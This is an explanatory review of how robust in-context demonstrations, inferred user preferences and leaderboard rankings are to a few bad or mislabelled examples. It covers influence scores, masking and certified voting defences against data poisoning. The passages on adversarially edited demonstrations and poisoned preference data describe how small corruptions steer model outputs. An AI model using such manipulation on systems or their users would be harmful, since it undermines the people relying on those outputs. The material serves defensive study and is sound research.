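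The scores also helped decide which demonstrations to drop. When half of the 20 demonstrations were removed, accuracy on the subjectivity task was 74.7% if the scores guided the choice and 65.4% if it was random. Scores computed with Vicuna-7B also worked for GPT-3.5, raising accuracy by an average of 17.9 points over random removal. This seems to conflict with Nguyen and Wong's finding that which examples help depends on the model. A likely explanation is that the prompts in *DETAIL*'s removal tests contained deliberately wrong labels, which are bad for almost any model, whereas most of Nguyen and Wong's examples were correct and differed in subtler ways.

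Influence can also be scored without running the language model at all. In *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*, M.S., Van and Wu (2024) train a small classifier on embeddings (numerical summaries of the texts) from a model that needs less compute, then compute influence on that classifier. This takes about one run of that model per example. In *DETAIL*'s tests, a method of this kind beat random removal on two tasks and lost to it on two, so the language model's own internal states probably do carry useful information.

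Benihaddadene and colleagues studied tabular foundation models, transformers that take labelled rows of a table as demonstrations and predict the label of a new row. They used up to 4,096 rows from each of 38 datasets and corrupted 20% of the labels. A randomly chosen row with a corrupted label had a higher self-influence than a randomly chosen clean row 88% of the time in one model and 89% in the other. Leave-one-out separated the rows correctly 90% and 80% of the time, but took hundreds of times as long.

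*DETAIL*'s score reached only 47% and 37%, worse than chance. Benihaddadene and colleagues attribute this to the score counting the whole ridge penalty as part of each demonstration's error, so it estimates the effect of removing the demonstration and the penalty together. A method that works on 20 demonstrations in a language model can therefore fail elsewhere, and the reverse may be true of *TICDA*.

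### Why a handful of examples is the hard case

There are good reasons to think *TICDA*'s 88% would not carry over to a prompt with five demonstrations, one of them mislabelled. If it did, the mislabelled demonstration would have the highest score of the five between 60% and 88% of the time.

The formula estimates the effect of a tiny change in weight, while deleting one of five demonstrations removes a fifth of the evidence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that, for least squares, the exact effect of deleting an example is the influence estimate divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. If $h$ is 0.01, the estimate is almost exact. The leverages add up to the number of weights, so they are usually much higher when there are few examples. With two weights and five examples, they average 0.4.

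Self-influence can badly underrate a bad example. The fitted line missed the earlier 500-word summary of a twenty-page document by only 7 words. Although the summary's leverage is 0.984, its self-influence is therefore only about $0.984\times 7.1^2\approx 50$, while two of the good examples score around 350. Leave-one-out clearly identifies the bad example. A line fitted without the summary misses it by 444 words, whereas no good example is more than about 51 words from a line fitted without that example.

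Benihaddadene and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are inaccurate when there are fewer demonstrations than dimensions, because leverages then approach one. This is always true of a short prompt, since a typical language model represents each demonstration with thousands of numbers. *DETAIL* uses a penalty and compresses the numbers to about a thousand, but a prompt with 20 demonstrations still has far fewer demonstrations than dimensions.

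The method also assumes that deleting a demonstration leaves the model's internal states for the others unchanged. Benihaddadene and colleagues measured this in one of their models. Deleting one of 4,096 demonstrations changed the states for the rest by about 0.5%, and deleting one of 512 changed them by 2.9%. The change roughly doubled each time the number of demonstrations halved. Extending that trend to five demonstrations gives a change of almost 300%. That figure can't be taken literally, but it does mean that the assumption has no support at that size.

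Fortunately, a prompt this short doesn't need an estimate, since running every single and paired deletion is cheap.

### Finding the worst subset, and how bad examples hide one another

Sometimes the harm comes from several examples at once. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) studied this problem in economics, asking whether removing a few observations could overturn a study's conclusion. Checking every group of four in a sample of 400 would take over a billion analyses, or more than 33 years at one second each.

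Their method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, gives each observation a weight $w_n$, normally 1, and calculates how the result $\phi$ responds to a small change in each weight:

$$\phi(w)\approx\phi(\mathbf 1)+\sum_n (w_n-1)\,\psi_n,\qquad \psi_n=\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_n}\Big|_{w=\mathbf 1}.$$

Deleting an observation sets its weight to 0, so the formula predicts that the result changes by $-\psi_n$. Predicted changes add up, so the worst group of four is the four observations with the largest predicted changes in the unwanted direction. The analyst then deletes that group and repeats the analysis. If the conclusion changes, this proves that it is fragile, however rough the approximation was. In a study of small loans in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that one observation out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

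The weak point is the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up. Suppose a user wants summaries with a fixed number of words per page. Three good demonstrations summarise documents of 1, 2 and 3 pages in 20, 40 and 60 words. Two bad ones each summarise a 20-page document in 2,000 words. The least-squares estimate of the number of words per page is $\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2$, where $x$ is the document's length in pages and $y$ is the summary's length in words.

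| Demonstrations deleted | Estimated words per page | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | – |
| The 3-page good one | 99.5 | +0.9 |
| One bad one | 97.3 | −1.3 |
| Both bad ones | 20.0 | −78.6 |

Someone who deleted one demonstration at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much. Each bad example keeps the estimate high while the other is gone, an effect that statisticians call masking. Hu and colleagues show that deleting all $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$ has

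$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. Here $c=2$ and $h=400/814\approx0.49$, so the ratio is about 59. It grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$.

Adding up the examples' influences predicts that deleting both bad examples would lower the estimate by 1.4 words per page, when the true drop is 78.6. The method does identify the right pair, so refitting without them would give the correct figure, but anyone who didn't refit would wrongly conclude that the estimate is stable.

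Masking can occur in a language model even when the effects of the demonstrations simply add together in log odds. Suppose the log odds of the intended behaviour are 2 without any bad demonstrations, and each bad one lowers them by 4. With two bad ones, the log odds are −6 and the probability of the intended behaviour is 0.2%. Deleting one raises the probability to 12%, and deleting both raises it to 88%. Each deletion adds 4 to the log odds, so tests that measure log odds are less prone to this kind of masking than tests that count right answers.

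Repeating the analysis doesn't help if the method has picked the wrong examples. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and added ten outliers that made the overall slope positive. The ten points that the method ranked as most influential were a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and deleting them left the slope positive. The method also failed with a single outlier. When that point lay a million units away, the fitted line passed almost exactly through it, so its estimated influence was close to zero.

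A better procedure is to delete the most influential example, repeat the analysis and recalculate every score before deleting the next. In the summary example, this finds both bad demonstrations in two steps, because the second stands out once the first is gone. Huang and colleagues compared several methods, and only this step-by-step search, using exact effects of deletion instead of influence estimates, passed all their tests. Benihaddadene and colleagues also got better results when they removed 5% of the rows at a time and recalculated the scores.

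Step-by-step deletion can still fail on data designed to defeat it, which matters if an adversary wrote the demonstrations. Failing to find a harmful group also does not prove that a result is robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave this warning in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, where they applied Broderick and colleagues' method to leaderboards.

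All these searches delete examples, whereas a breakdown count usually concerns replacing them. A deletion test can find a bad example already in the prompt, but it can't measure how much damage a new one could do.

### The cost of choosing the best prompt

Any method that tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores highest on the validation questions will overestimate how good that prompt is, because some prompts score well by luck and this selection favours them. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, November 2026) works out how large this effect can be.

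They define the context capacity $\kappa$ as the amount of information about the data that the final prompt carries as a result of the selection. If someone chooses among $M$ prompts fixed in advance, $\kappa$ is at most $\log M$. If the reported score is an average over $k$ examples, the expected difference between that score and the prompt's true performance is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2k}}.$$

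The bound comes from how far the highest of many scores is likely to exceed the average by chance. A prompt's accuracy on $k$ questions has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt k$, and the highest-scoring of $M$ equally good prompts will be at most about $\sqrt{2\log M}$ standard deviations above average. Multiplying the two gives $\sqrt{\log M/(2k)}$. Li and Long also prove that some selection procedures reach an error of this order, so no general bound can be much tighter.

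Choosing the best of 64 prompts on 64 questions could inflate accuracy by up to 18 points on average. Lowering that bound to 5 points would take about 830 questions. Repeated editing raises the bound, because five rounds with four possible edits each amount to choosing among 1,024 prompts. With 64 questions, the bound is then 23 points.

Real prompts usually do better than the bound, partly because different prompts tend to get the same questions right. Li and Long tested the bound by choosing among 64 ways of selecting demonstrations for sorting bank customers' messages. A stricter version, which should hold with high probability, held in all 12,000 trials for each of two models, usually with some margin. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. Chang and Jia chose 20 examples from 1,000, which can be done in about $e^{96}$ ways. With the 100 validation questions they used for two-label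 tasks, the formula would allow an error of 69 points.

Their reported gains are still real, because they measured them on 1,000 separate test questions. Under Li and Long's analysis, such a test carries no penalty, provided that nobody used those questions to choose the prompt, edit it or decide when to stop. Nguyen and Wong also used separate test questions, so the 16.3-point gap avoids the simplest form of this problem. But it is the largest of 36 results, so luck probably contributed to it.

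Searching for the worst prompt has the same bias in the other direction. An experimenter who tries 64 corrupted prompts on 64 questions and reports the most damaging one could overstate the damage by up to 18 points on average, which might make the estimated breakdown count too low. Retesting the most damaging prompt on new questions would show how much of the damage was real.

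## How fragile are preferences inferred from a few choices?

A preference comparison carries much less information than a demonstration. It has only two possible outcomes, so five comparisons can distinguish at most 32 kinds of user. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to infer a preference from these comparisons. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Developers now use it to train reward models, which score a language model's replies during its training.

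The model gives each option $i$ a score $u_i$ and assumes that only the difference between scores matters:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

The gap $u_A-u_B$ is therefore the log odds of choosing $A$. If $A$ wins $a$ comparisons and $B$ wins $b$, the gap that makes this record most probable is $\log(a/b)$.

### Four choices to one

Suppose someone chooses the brief reply over the detailed one in four of five comparisons. The estimated gap between the two is $\log 4\approx 1.39$, which gives a predicted 80% chance of choosing the brief reply.

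| Choices for brief and detailed | Estimated gap | Predicted chance of choosing brief |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | infinite | 100% |
| 4–1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 3–2 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 2–3 | −0.41 | 40% |

Reversing one of the four choices weakens the preference, and reversing two flips its sign. The breakdown count for the direction of the preference is therefore 2.

By the classical definition, the count is only 1, because deleting the single choice of the detailed reply leaves a record of four to nil and makes the estimated preference for brevity infinite. Deleting examples can't make an average of summary lengths infinite. An infinite estimate is harmless if the user only wants to know which style they prefer, but it causes harm if the assistant has to weigh brevity against something else, such as accuracy, because no amount of accuracy could then make up for a longer reply.

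A few consistent choices normally produce infinite estimates. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that all the scores are finite only if, however the options are split into two groups, something in each group has beaten something in the other. Someone whose choices all follow a single ranking never meets this condition, because nothing ever beats their favourite, so the method gives finite scores only when a person's choices contradict each other at least once.

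The standard remedy is a prior or a penalty on large scores. One simple prior acts like adding one imaginary win for each option. Four to nil then becomes five to one, with a gap of 1.61, and four to one becomes five to two, with a gap of 0.92. Two reversed choices still flip the sign, so this prior makes the estimate less extreme without raising the breakdown count.

Even choosing brevity four times out of five is weak evidence of a preference for it. The estimated log-odds of choosing brevity have a standard error of about 1.12, so a 95% interval for the chance of choosing it runs from 31% to 97%. Someone with no preference would split five choices at least this unevenly, in either direction, 37.5% of the time.

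### Choices with several features

In practice, each comparison usually involves two new replies, so a separate score for each reply says nothing about the next one. A more useful version scores replies by their features. If $d$ lists the features of reply $A$ minus those of reply $B$, and $w$ gives the user's weight on each feature, then

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot d}}.$$

This is logistic regression on the differences between options, so the problem of leverage returns. Suppose price is the only feature. Someone books the cheaper of two hotel rooms four times, saving \$10 each time, then once books a room that costs \$50 more because it is next to a conference. With one feature, the most probable weight has the same sign as the sum of the signed differences. The user saved \$40 in total and spent an extra \$50, so the fitted weight on price is positive, as if they preferred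 higher prices. Each choice affects the sum in proportion to the difference between the options, so the last choice outweighs the other four combined.

Adding features makes errors harder to notice. Suppose there are $n$ choices and $p$ features, and the differences are in general position (no special alignments among them). A standard counting formula gives the number of possible records that some set of weights explains perfectly:

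$$2\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Of the 32 possible records of five choices, 10 can be fitted perfectly by some weighting of two features, 22 by some weighting of three, 30 with four and all 32 with five. So when there are five or more features, as in a writing style, a mistaken choice among the five never contradicts the others.

With two features, each possible weighting can be represented as a direction on a circle. Each choice rules out half of the circle, and the five choices together divide it into ten arcs that average 36 degrees. A consistent record narrows the weights to one of these arcs. If one choice is then reversed, the record contradicts itself in three of the five cases. In the other two, the reversed choice forms an edge of the arc, so the weights move to a neighbouring arc and the error is undetectable. These two choices are also the ones that do most to narrow down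 the weights.

A contradiction between two choices doesn't prove that one was a mistake. The person may prefer brevity at work and detail at home, and one fixed set of weights can't represent that.

### Strong preferences magnify small errors

The Bradley–Terry model also predicts choices between options that the user never compared directly. Because score gaps add up, the odds multiply:

$$\text{odds}(A\text{ over }C)=\text{odds}(A\text{ over }B)\times\text{odds}(B\text{ over }C).$$

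Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that inferring one preference from others can turn a tiny error into a large one. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ with probability 0.99 and $B$ beats $C$ with probability 0.01. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, which multiply to give even odds for $A$ against $C$. If the first probability rises by 0.9 percentage points to 0.999, its odds become 999 to 1, and the probability that $A$ beats $C$ rises by 41 points to 0.91.

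In one paper's example, a dataset implies a probability of 0.99 for preferring $A$ to $B$ and 0.02 for preferring $B$ to $C$. Two training runs learn slightly different values for the first probability, 0.9999 and 0.9801. By the paper's formula, one model would then choose $A$ over $C$ 99.5% of the time (the paper gives 96%, apparently a slip) and the other about 50%.

The effect arises because both $A$ and $C$ beat $B$ almost every time. Two chess grandmasters will each beat a beginner in nearly every game, so we learn very little from those games about which grandmaster is better. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty in any smooth model where the probability depends only on the difference between scores.

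On the log-odds scale, raising the first probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to both the gap between $A$ and $B$ and the gap between $A$ and $C$. The practical difficulty is that the prediction for $A$ against $C$ depends on which value is right, and the two values are hard to tell apart from data. Five wins out of five have a probability of 95% if the true figure is 0.99 and 99.5% if it is 0.999, so that record favours 0.999 by only 1.05 to 1.

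The affected region is small if all probabilities are equally likely. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for its area implies that one preference changes more than twice as fast as another in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. But a few consistent choices push the estimates towards 0 and 1, where the sensitivity is greatest. For example, a user who rejects the same terrible reply in every comparison will produce very confident scores but reveal almost nothing about the good replies.

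### Three hotel bookings

Researchers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the choices a language model makes, though the language model doesn't itself fit one to the choices in its prompt. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three models to book hotel rooms on a user's behalf. Each model chose one room from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features, including access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails. Dividing the fitted weight on a feature by the weight on price gives the amount the model would pay for that feature.

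In some runs, the prompt also described the user's past choices. When it listed three bookings in which the user always took the more expensive room, the value the models placed on club access rose six- to tenfold. The table compares this with the effect of a short note saying that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible.

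| Model | Value of club access with no user information (HK\$) | Multiple after three expensive choices | Multiple after the business-trip note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | 10.1 | 109 |

For two of the three models, three past choices had about as much effect as an explicit statement that money was no object. The direction of the change is reasonable, since someone who keeps choosing the more expensive room probably cares less about price. But a user who ignored price would still have a one-in-eight chance of picking the more expensive of two random rooms three times in a row, so these choices are weak evidence of anything more extreme than indifference to price.

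The exact multiples are less informative than they seem. Rooms cost between HK\$1,600 and HK\$3,200, so no pair differed by more than HK\$1,600, yet all three models' valuations of club access ended up above HK\$8,500. Such high valuations come from dividing by a weight on price that has become relatively small. They resemble the infinite estimate from four choices to nil. When Reusens and colleagues combined the business-trip note with the three expensive choices, Gemini's weight on price changed sign, as in the conference hotel example, and the model appeared to prefer paying more.

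Past choices raised Llama's valuation of a harbour view by a factor of 25.7, the largest increase reported for them, but the baseline was unreliable. Without user information, the model valued the view at HK\$511 with the rooms in one order and HK\$193 with them in the other. Wording also had a large effect. Removing the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the value of club access in all three models, and a more glowing description of the view doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Three expensive choices affected the value of club access more than these changes affected valuations, but not by an order of magnitude.

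A single past choice had less predictable effects. One clear example of the user taking the cheaper room lowered every valuation in Llama and Gemini, as one would expect, but in GPT-4o it raised every valuation except the minibar's. Three examples of the user choosing the cheaper option lowered most valuations in all three models. So one example can move a model in the wrong direction even when it is typical of the user.

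These results measure influence rather than breakdown, because the three choices behind each multiple all agreed. But they show how quickly the models adopt an extreme preference. If three expensive bookings happened to be business trips, the assistant could badly overspend on the user's next holiday.

### More choices, and cleaner ones

Two methods from 2025 try to infer an individual's preferences from a few examples, and both do better with more of them. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on over a million synthetic comparisons from simulated users. The aim was for it to pick up a new user's tastes from a few comparisons in the prompt. A judge model, GPT-4o, then compared its replies with those of the original, unpersonalised model, using a description of the user:

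| Comparisons in the prompt | Share of judgments won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

The first comparison seems to account for almost half of the improvement over a 50% win rate, but part of that gain probably comes from the training itself. A model trained with the same objective, but apparently without any individual's choices in the prompt, won 72.4% of the time, about as often as FSPO with four comparisons. In a study with 50 real people, FSPO beat the original model 68% of the time.

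Singh and colleagues did not test what happens when one of the comparisons is atypical or mistaken, and they tried to remove such cases from the training data. They had the judge label every pair twice, once with the replies in each order, and dropped pairs for which its answer changed. They also added details to each simulated user's description until the labels were consistent. The entropy of repeated labels for the same pairs, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. For a yes-or-no label, that is like going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

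Clean data helped the model learn, but it may also have made the model rely too heavily on each choice. For a Bayesian learner that assumes 3% of labels are wrong, each choice multiplies the odds by about 32. If real people choose less consistently than that, the learner will give every choice too much weight. A model trained on noisier users would presumably need more comparisons to reach the same win rate but would recover better from a wrong label. Training data had a similar effect on the small transformers trained on clean and altered prompts.

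The second method, PROSE, works from writing samples instead of comparisons. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a language model describes the user's style, drafts a text from that description, compares the draft with what the user wrote, and revises the description. Each simulated user supplied five samples, and the drafts improved with more samples.

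PROSE includes a safeguard against odd samples. It splits the description into separate preferences, such as "use emojis", and scores each one against up to three relevant earlier samples, from −2 (contradicted) to 2 (confirmed). It then drops any preference whose average score is below a threshold. The safeguard improved results by only 1.5% to 1.7%. This is weak evidence of how much it would help with an atypical sample, because the simulated users followed the same preferences in every sample.

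Under the scoring rule, the protection seems to depend on when the odd sample arrives. If it comes fourth, the preferences found only in that sample score about 0 against the three earlier ones, and PROSE drops them. If it comes first, PROSE has nothing to check it against. When the fourth sample arrives, a preference found only in the first scores 2 against the first sample and 0 against the second and third, for an average of 0.67. PROSE keeps it at the threshold of 0.5 that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used with GPT-4o. The threshold of 0.75 they used with the largest Qwen model would remove it, but a single contradictory sample can then also remove a genuine preference, because scores of 2, 2 and −2 also average 0.67.

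### Two votes out of 57,477

Preferences inferred from a large sample can still be fragile. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In the leaderboard study mentioned earlier, Huang and colleagues found that deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) could swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. They confirmed the swap by recalculating the ranking.

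In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model. One visitor asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred a list that mostly ignored C++. Each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to how surprising the result is, so such upsets have a strong effect. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down by 0.9 units and a win pulls it up by only 0.1, so one upset cancels nine expected wins.

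But even the most surprising vote can't pull by more than one unit, so two votes can change the leader only if the top two are almost tied. To see how the margin matters, take a simple contest between two options. If the leader has $a$ votes and the other has $b$, the number of reversed votes needed to change the winner is

$$\Big\lfloor\frac{a-b}{2}\Big\rfloor+1.$$

| Votes | Result | Leader's share | Reversals needed |
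|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4–1 | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 501–499 | 50.1% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 800–200 | 80% | 301 |
| 50,000 | 25,001–24,999 | 50.002% | 2 |

More votes raise the count if the share of the vote stays fixed. But a growing leaderboard also tends to attract more closely matched competitors, and the narrower margin can cancel the benefit of the extra votes.

Real rankings support this. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the top-ranked model took 38 deletions, even though the dataset was smaller. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63. Sports rankings show the same pattern. Changing the top team in a set of 109,892 basketball games took 17 deletions, and changing the top player in just 278 tennis matches took 6.

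MT-bench, which compares six models, was much sturdier. It has only 3,355 human votes, but changing the top-ranked model required deleting 92 of them, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses expert judges, mostly graduate students, and 80 questions written to bring out differences between models. Both would widen the margins between models. Having only six models also means fewer close rivals, and the study can't separate these explanations.

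As with prompts, the worst case is very different from the average. Deleting a random 1% of the votes on Chatbot Arena (about 575) left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, including MT-bench, deleting a random 1% never changed the leader. So the small number of deletions needed to change Chatbot Arena's leader is mainly a concern if someone can choose which votes count, or if the people who cast the decisive votes were unusual.

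A reversal also does less harm when the margin is narrow. If two models are nearly tied, users lose little when the wrong one ranks first. Similarly, someone who prefers brief replies 50.1% of the time will hardly notice an assistant that leans the other way. The user who chose brevity in four comparisons out of five also has a breakdown count of 2, but their preference may be strong. If two of those choices were mistakes, the assistant could keep giving them replies they dislike.

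## How can a specification be made harder to break, and what does that cost?

Splitting the examples into groups and taking a vote guarantees that the result will withstand a known number of bad examples. Adversarial training and disabling attention heads, which change the model, offer no such guarantee, nor does selecting examples by score, which changes the prompt.

### One bad example, one vote

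Levine and Feizi (2020) developed the method for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They divided a training set into groups, trained a separate classifier on each group, and gave each new image the label that most of the classifiers chose. A user could do the same with demonstrations, for example by splitting nine labelled customer messages into three prompts with three messages each. The model would label the new message once per prompt, and the user would keep the most common label.

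Each example appears in only one prompt, so replacing it can change at most one vote. A changed vote can take one away from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, then $m$ bad examples can't change the result as long as

$$v_1-v_2>2m.$$

If nine one-example prompts all agree, their majority vote tolerates four bad examples, which can at worst reduce it from 9–0 to 5–4. If three prompts with three examples each all agree, one bad example can reduce the vote to 2–1, and a second can reverse it. A single prompt with all nine examples has no guarantee.

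The calculation uses the votes the user sees, so it doesn't require knowing which examples are clean. If nine prompts agree and at most four of the examples are bad, the clean examples would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong for reasons other than the bad examples.

Levine and Feizi assign examples to groups with a hash, a number computed from the example itself, so adding or deleting one example never moves the others. Replacing an example then counts as two changes, a deletion from one group and an insertion into another, so the 9–0 vote tolerates only two replacements. With fixed slots, a replacement changes only one group, but an inserted example could push all the later ones into different groups. Hashing also produces uneven groups. With nine examples and nine groups, about three groups would be empty on average, so fixed slots make more sense for a handful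 of examples.

On handwritten digits, at least half of the test images provably kept their label after any 500 additions to or deletions from the training set. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the same guarantee held for nine such changes.

### What smaller groups give up

Nine groups have the best guarantee in theory, but one labelled message gives the model very little information about the boundary between refunds and repairs. Suppose there are two labels, and the model is right 60% of the time with one example and 90% of the time with three. If the votes are independent, the majority is right, and would stay right if one example were bad, 48% of the time with nine one-example prompts and 73% of the time with three three-example prompts.

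A bad example also wastes the good ones in its group. The table shows this for nine noiseless examples of a linear rule. Each group is just large enough to determine the rule, and the result is the median of the groups' answers. The last column comes from Rousseeuw's bound.

| Unknown weights | Groups | Bad examples the groups tolerate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
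| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For classification, voting may be close to the best possible method. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about $N/n$ bad ones in a set of $N$. They prove this for several kinds of classification problem. If the conjecture holds generally, voting is within a constant factor of the optimum. The conjecture doesn't cover the rules in the table, because their outputs are numerical.

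The conjecture also suggests improving the guarantee by reducing the number of examples each group needs. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified tolerance on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs just by making each classifier learn more from its share of the images. In a prompt, a written instruction could similarly reduce the number of examples needed. If an instruction plus one example works as well as three examples, nine examples can form nine groups instead of three and tolerate four bad examples instead of one. But the instruction appears in all nine prompts, so a mistake in it can change every vote.

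Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, worked out when such guarantees are possible against an adversary who knows the question in advance. If the number of bad examples $b$ grows more slowly than the sample size $m$, a vote can still learn, with certificates, any family of rules learnable from clean data. This fails in general if $b$ is a fixed share of $m$. For linear classifiers, the adversary may then be able to push the error rate to 100%.

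Gao and colleagues use a group size of $\sqrt{m/b}$ in one of their proofs, and this choice shows why slow growth is enough. It gives $\sqrt{mb}$ groups, and the bad examples can spoil at most $b$ of them, a share of $\sqrt{b/m}$. As the sample grows, the groups get larger and the spoiled share shrinks. With 10,000 examples and 100 bad ones, there are 1,000 groups of ten, and at most 10% are spoiled. With nine examples and one bad one, there are three groups of three, and a third are spoiled. The theorem is therefore useful for large datasets but offers little to someone with nine demonstrations.

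Another drawback of their method is that the winning answers need not follow any single rule in the family, because different groups can make up the majority on different questions. The answers might therefore not form a consistent policy.

### Voting on text

Voting only works if answers can match. Nine prompts would probably produce nine different summaries, each with one vote. To avoid this, Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time. They certify stability, which means that bad examples can't change the text at all, and validity, which means that bad examples can't make the models produce a particular harmful text.

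Validity is often much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose nine models vote on the next word, with five for "add", four for "pour" and none for "bleach". Changing one vote from "add" to "pour" makes "pour" the winner, so the word isn't stable. But making "bleach" the outright winner requires changing four votes, two from "add" and two from "pour".

Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 groups and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to force a different valid tool call. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics chip took 150 seconds per answer, up from 0.3.

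The guarantees for ordinary text were much shorter. With preference data split into 20 groups, the basic vote certified about the first six tokens against one changed example, and less than one token on average against nine changed examples. Real attacks were less effective than the theory allows. An attack that altered 10% of the preference data succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against the vote.

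All of these guarantees are for training data, and Ghitu and Wicker explicitly exclude attacks through the prompt. They describe a 2024 defence by Xiang and colleagues that works on the contents of a prompt by having the model answer separately from each retrieved document and then combining the answers. This approach may not carry over from retrieved documents to demonstrations, which have to define the task together.

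### Tests with only a few examples

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) starts from a handful of labelled examples. It uses a large pretrained model to turn each example into a list of numbers, then measures each example's distance from the new input. For each label, it discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest, then picks the label with the smallest average. With three examples per label and one distance trimmed from each end, only the middle distance counts, so one bad example per label can't move the average outside the range of the good examples' distances. In tests on images, FCert was as accurate as standard methods when no examples were bad, and it took about as much computation. But it compares examples outside the prompt, so it works only for tasks where the answer is a label.

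The closest test to voting over demonstrations comes from programming by example, in which software such as a spreadsheet works out a text transformation from a few inputs and outputs. Given "Ada Lovelace → Ada" and "Grace Hopper → Grace", it should learn to return the first word. If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", the rule "return the second word" fits just as many examples. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, searched for the most damaging edits of this kind. One edit was enough to break each of eight hand-picked tasks, while random typos broke them about 10% of the time.

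One defence splits the examples into groups, finds a program for each group, and takes a vote among the programs. Two programs count as agreeing if they give the same outputs on a set of test inputs, even if their code differs. A similar comparison could let people vote on demonstrations of a rule without needing identical text.

On a public benchmark, the vote made no difference, because the ordinary method already looks for the program that fits the most examples. With three examples, one edit spoiled 1 of 79 tasks and two edits spoiled all 79. With five, the search found no pair of edits that spoiled any of 66 tasks, but three edits spoiled all of them. The median breaks at the same counts, two of three and three of five. On a second benchmark, the attack spoiled 8 of 141 tasks for the ordinary method, while the vote recovered the right program in 129, so voting seems to have lost slightly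 more tasks than it saved.

The vote did succeed on every one of 30 generated tasks with five examples each. The intended rule and a rival rule disagreed on only one example in each task, and the adversary changed that one. Two of the three groups therefore contained no example that distinguished the rules, so the software must have chosen the intended rule for them by default. When Si and Zhang built tasks in which the software defaulted to the rival rule, the vote failed every time.

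Si and Zhang gave 20 tasks of the same type to language models as ordinary prompts, without the vote. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every answer right from clean examples and every answer wrong after one edit. The wrong answers seem reasonable, because the edit changed the only example that distinguished the intended rule from its rival. All the examples in the prompt then fit the rival rule, and a model that follows the evidence will follow that rule.

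### Robust averages of outputs

When the outputs are numbers, a robust average can replace the vote. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of AI judges that score a reply on several attributes at once. Such panels usually report the mean score, but *ROPOLL* uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, and it can discount a set of scores that look plausible individually but not together.

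Against errors of that kind, the geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the mean. It was better by orders of magnitude when some scores were far outside the scale, but a simple range check would catch most of those. When the judges were merely imprecise, the mean was still the best choice, so a robust method loses a little accuracy in that case.

Judges also tend to err on the same cases. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' errors. If each of three judges errs 10% of the time, at least two will err in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but in at least 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Splitting demonstrations into groups has the same weakness, because one model answers every prompt and its biases affect every answer.

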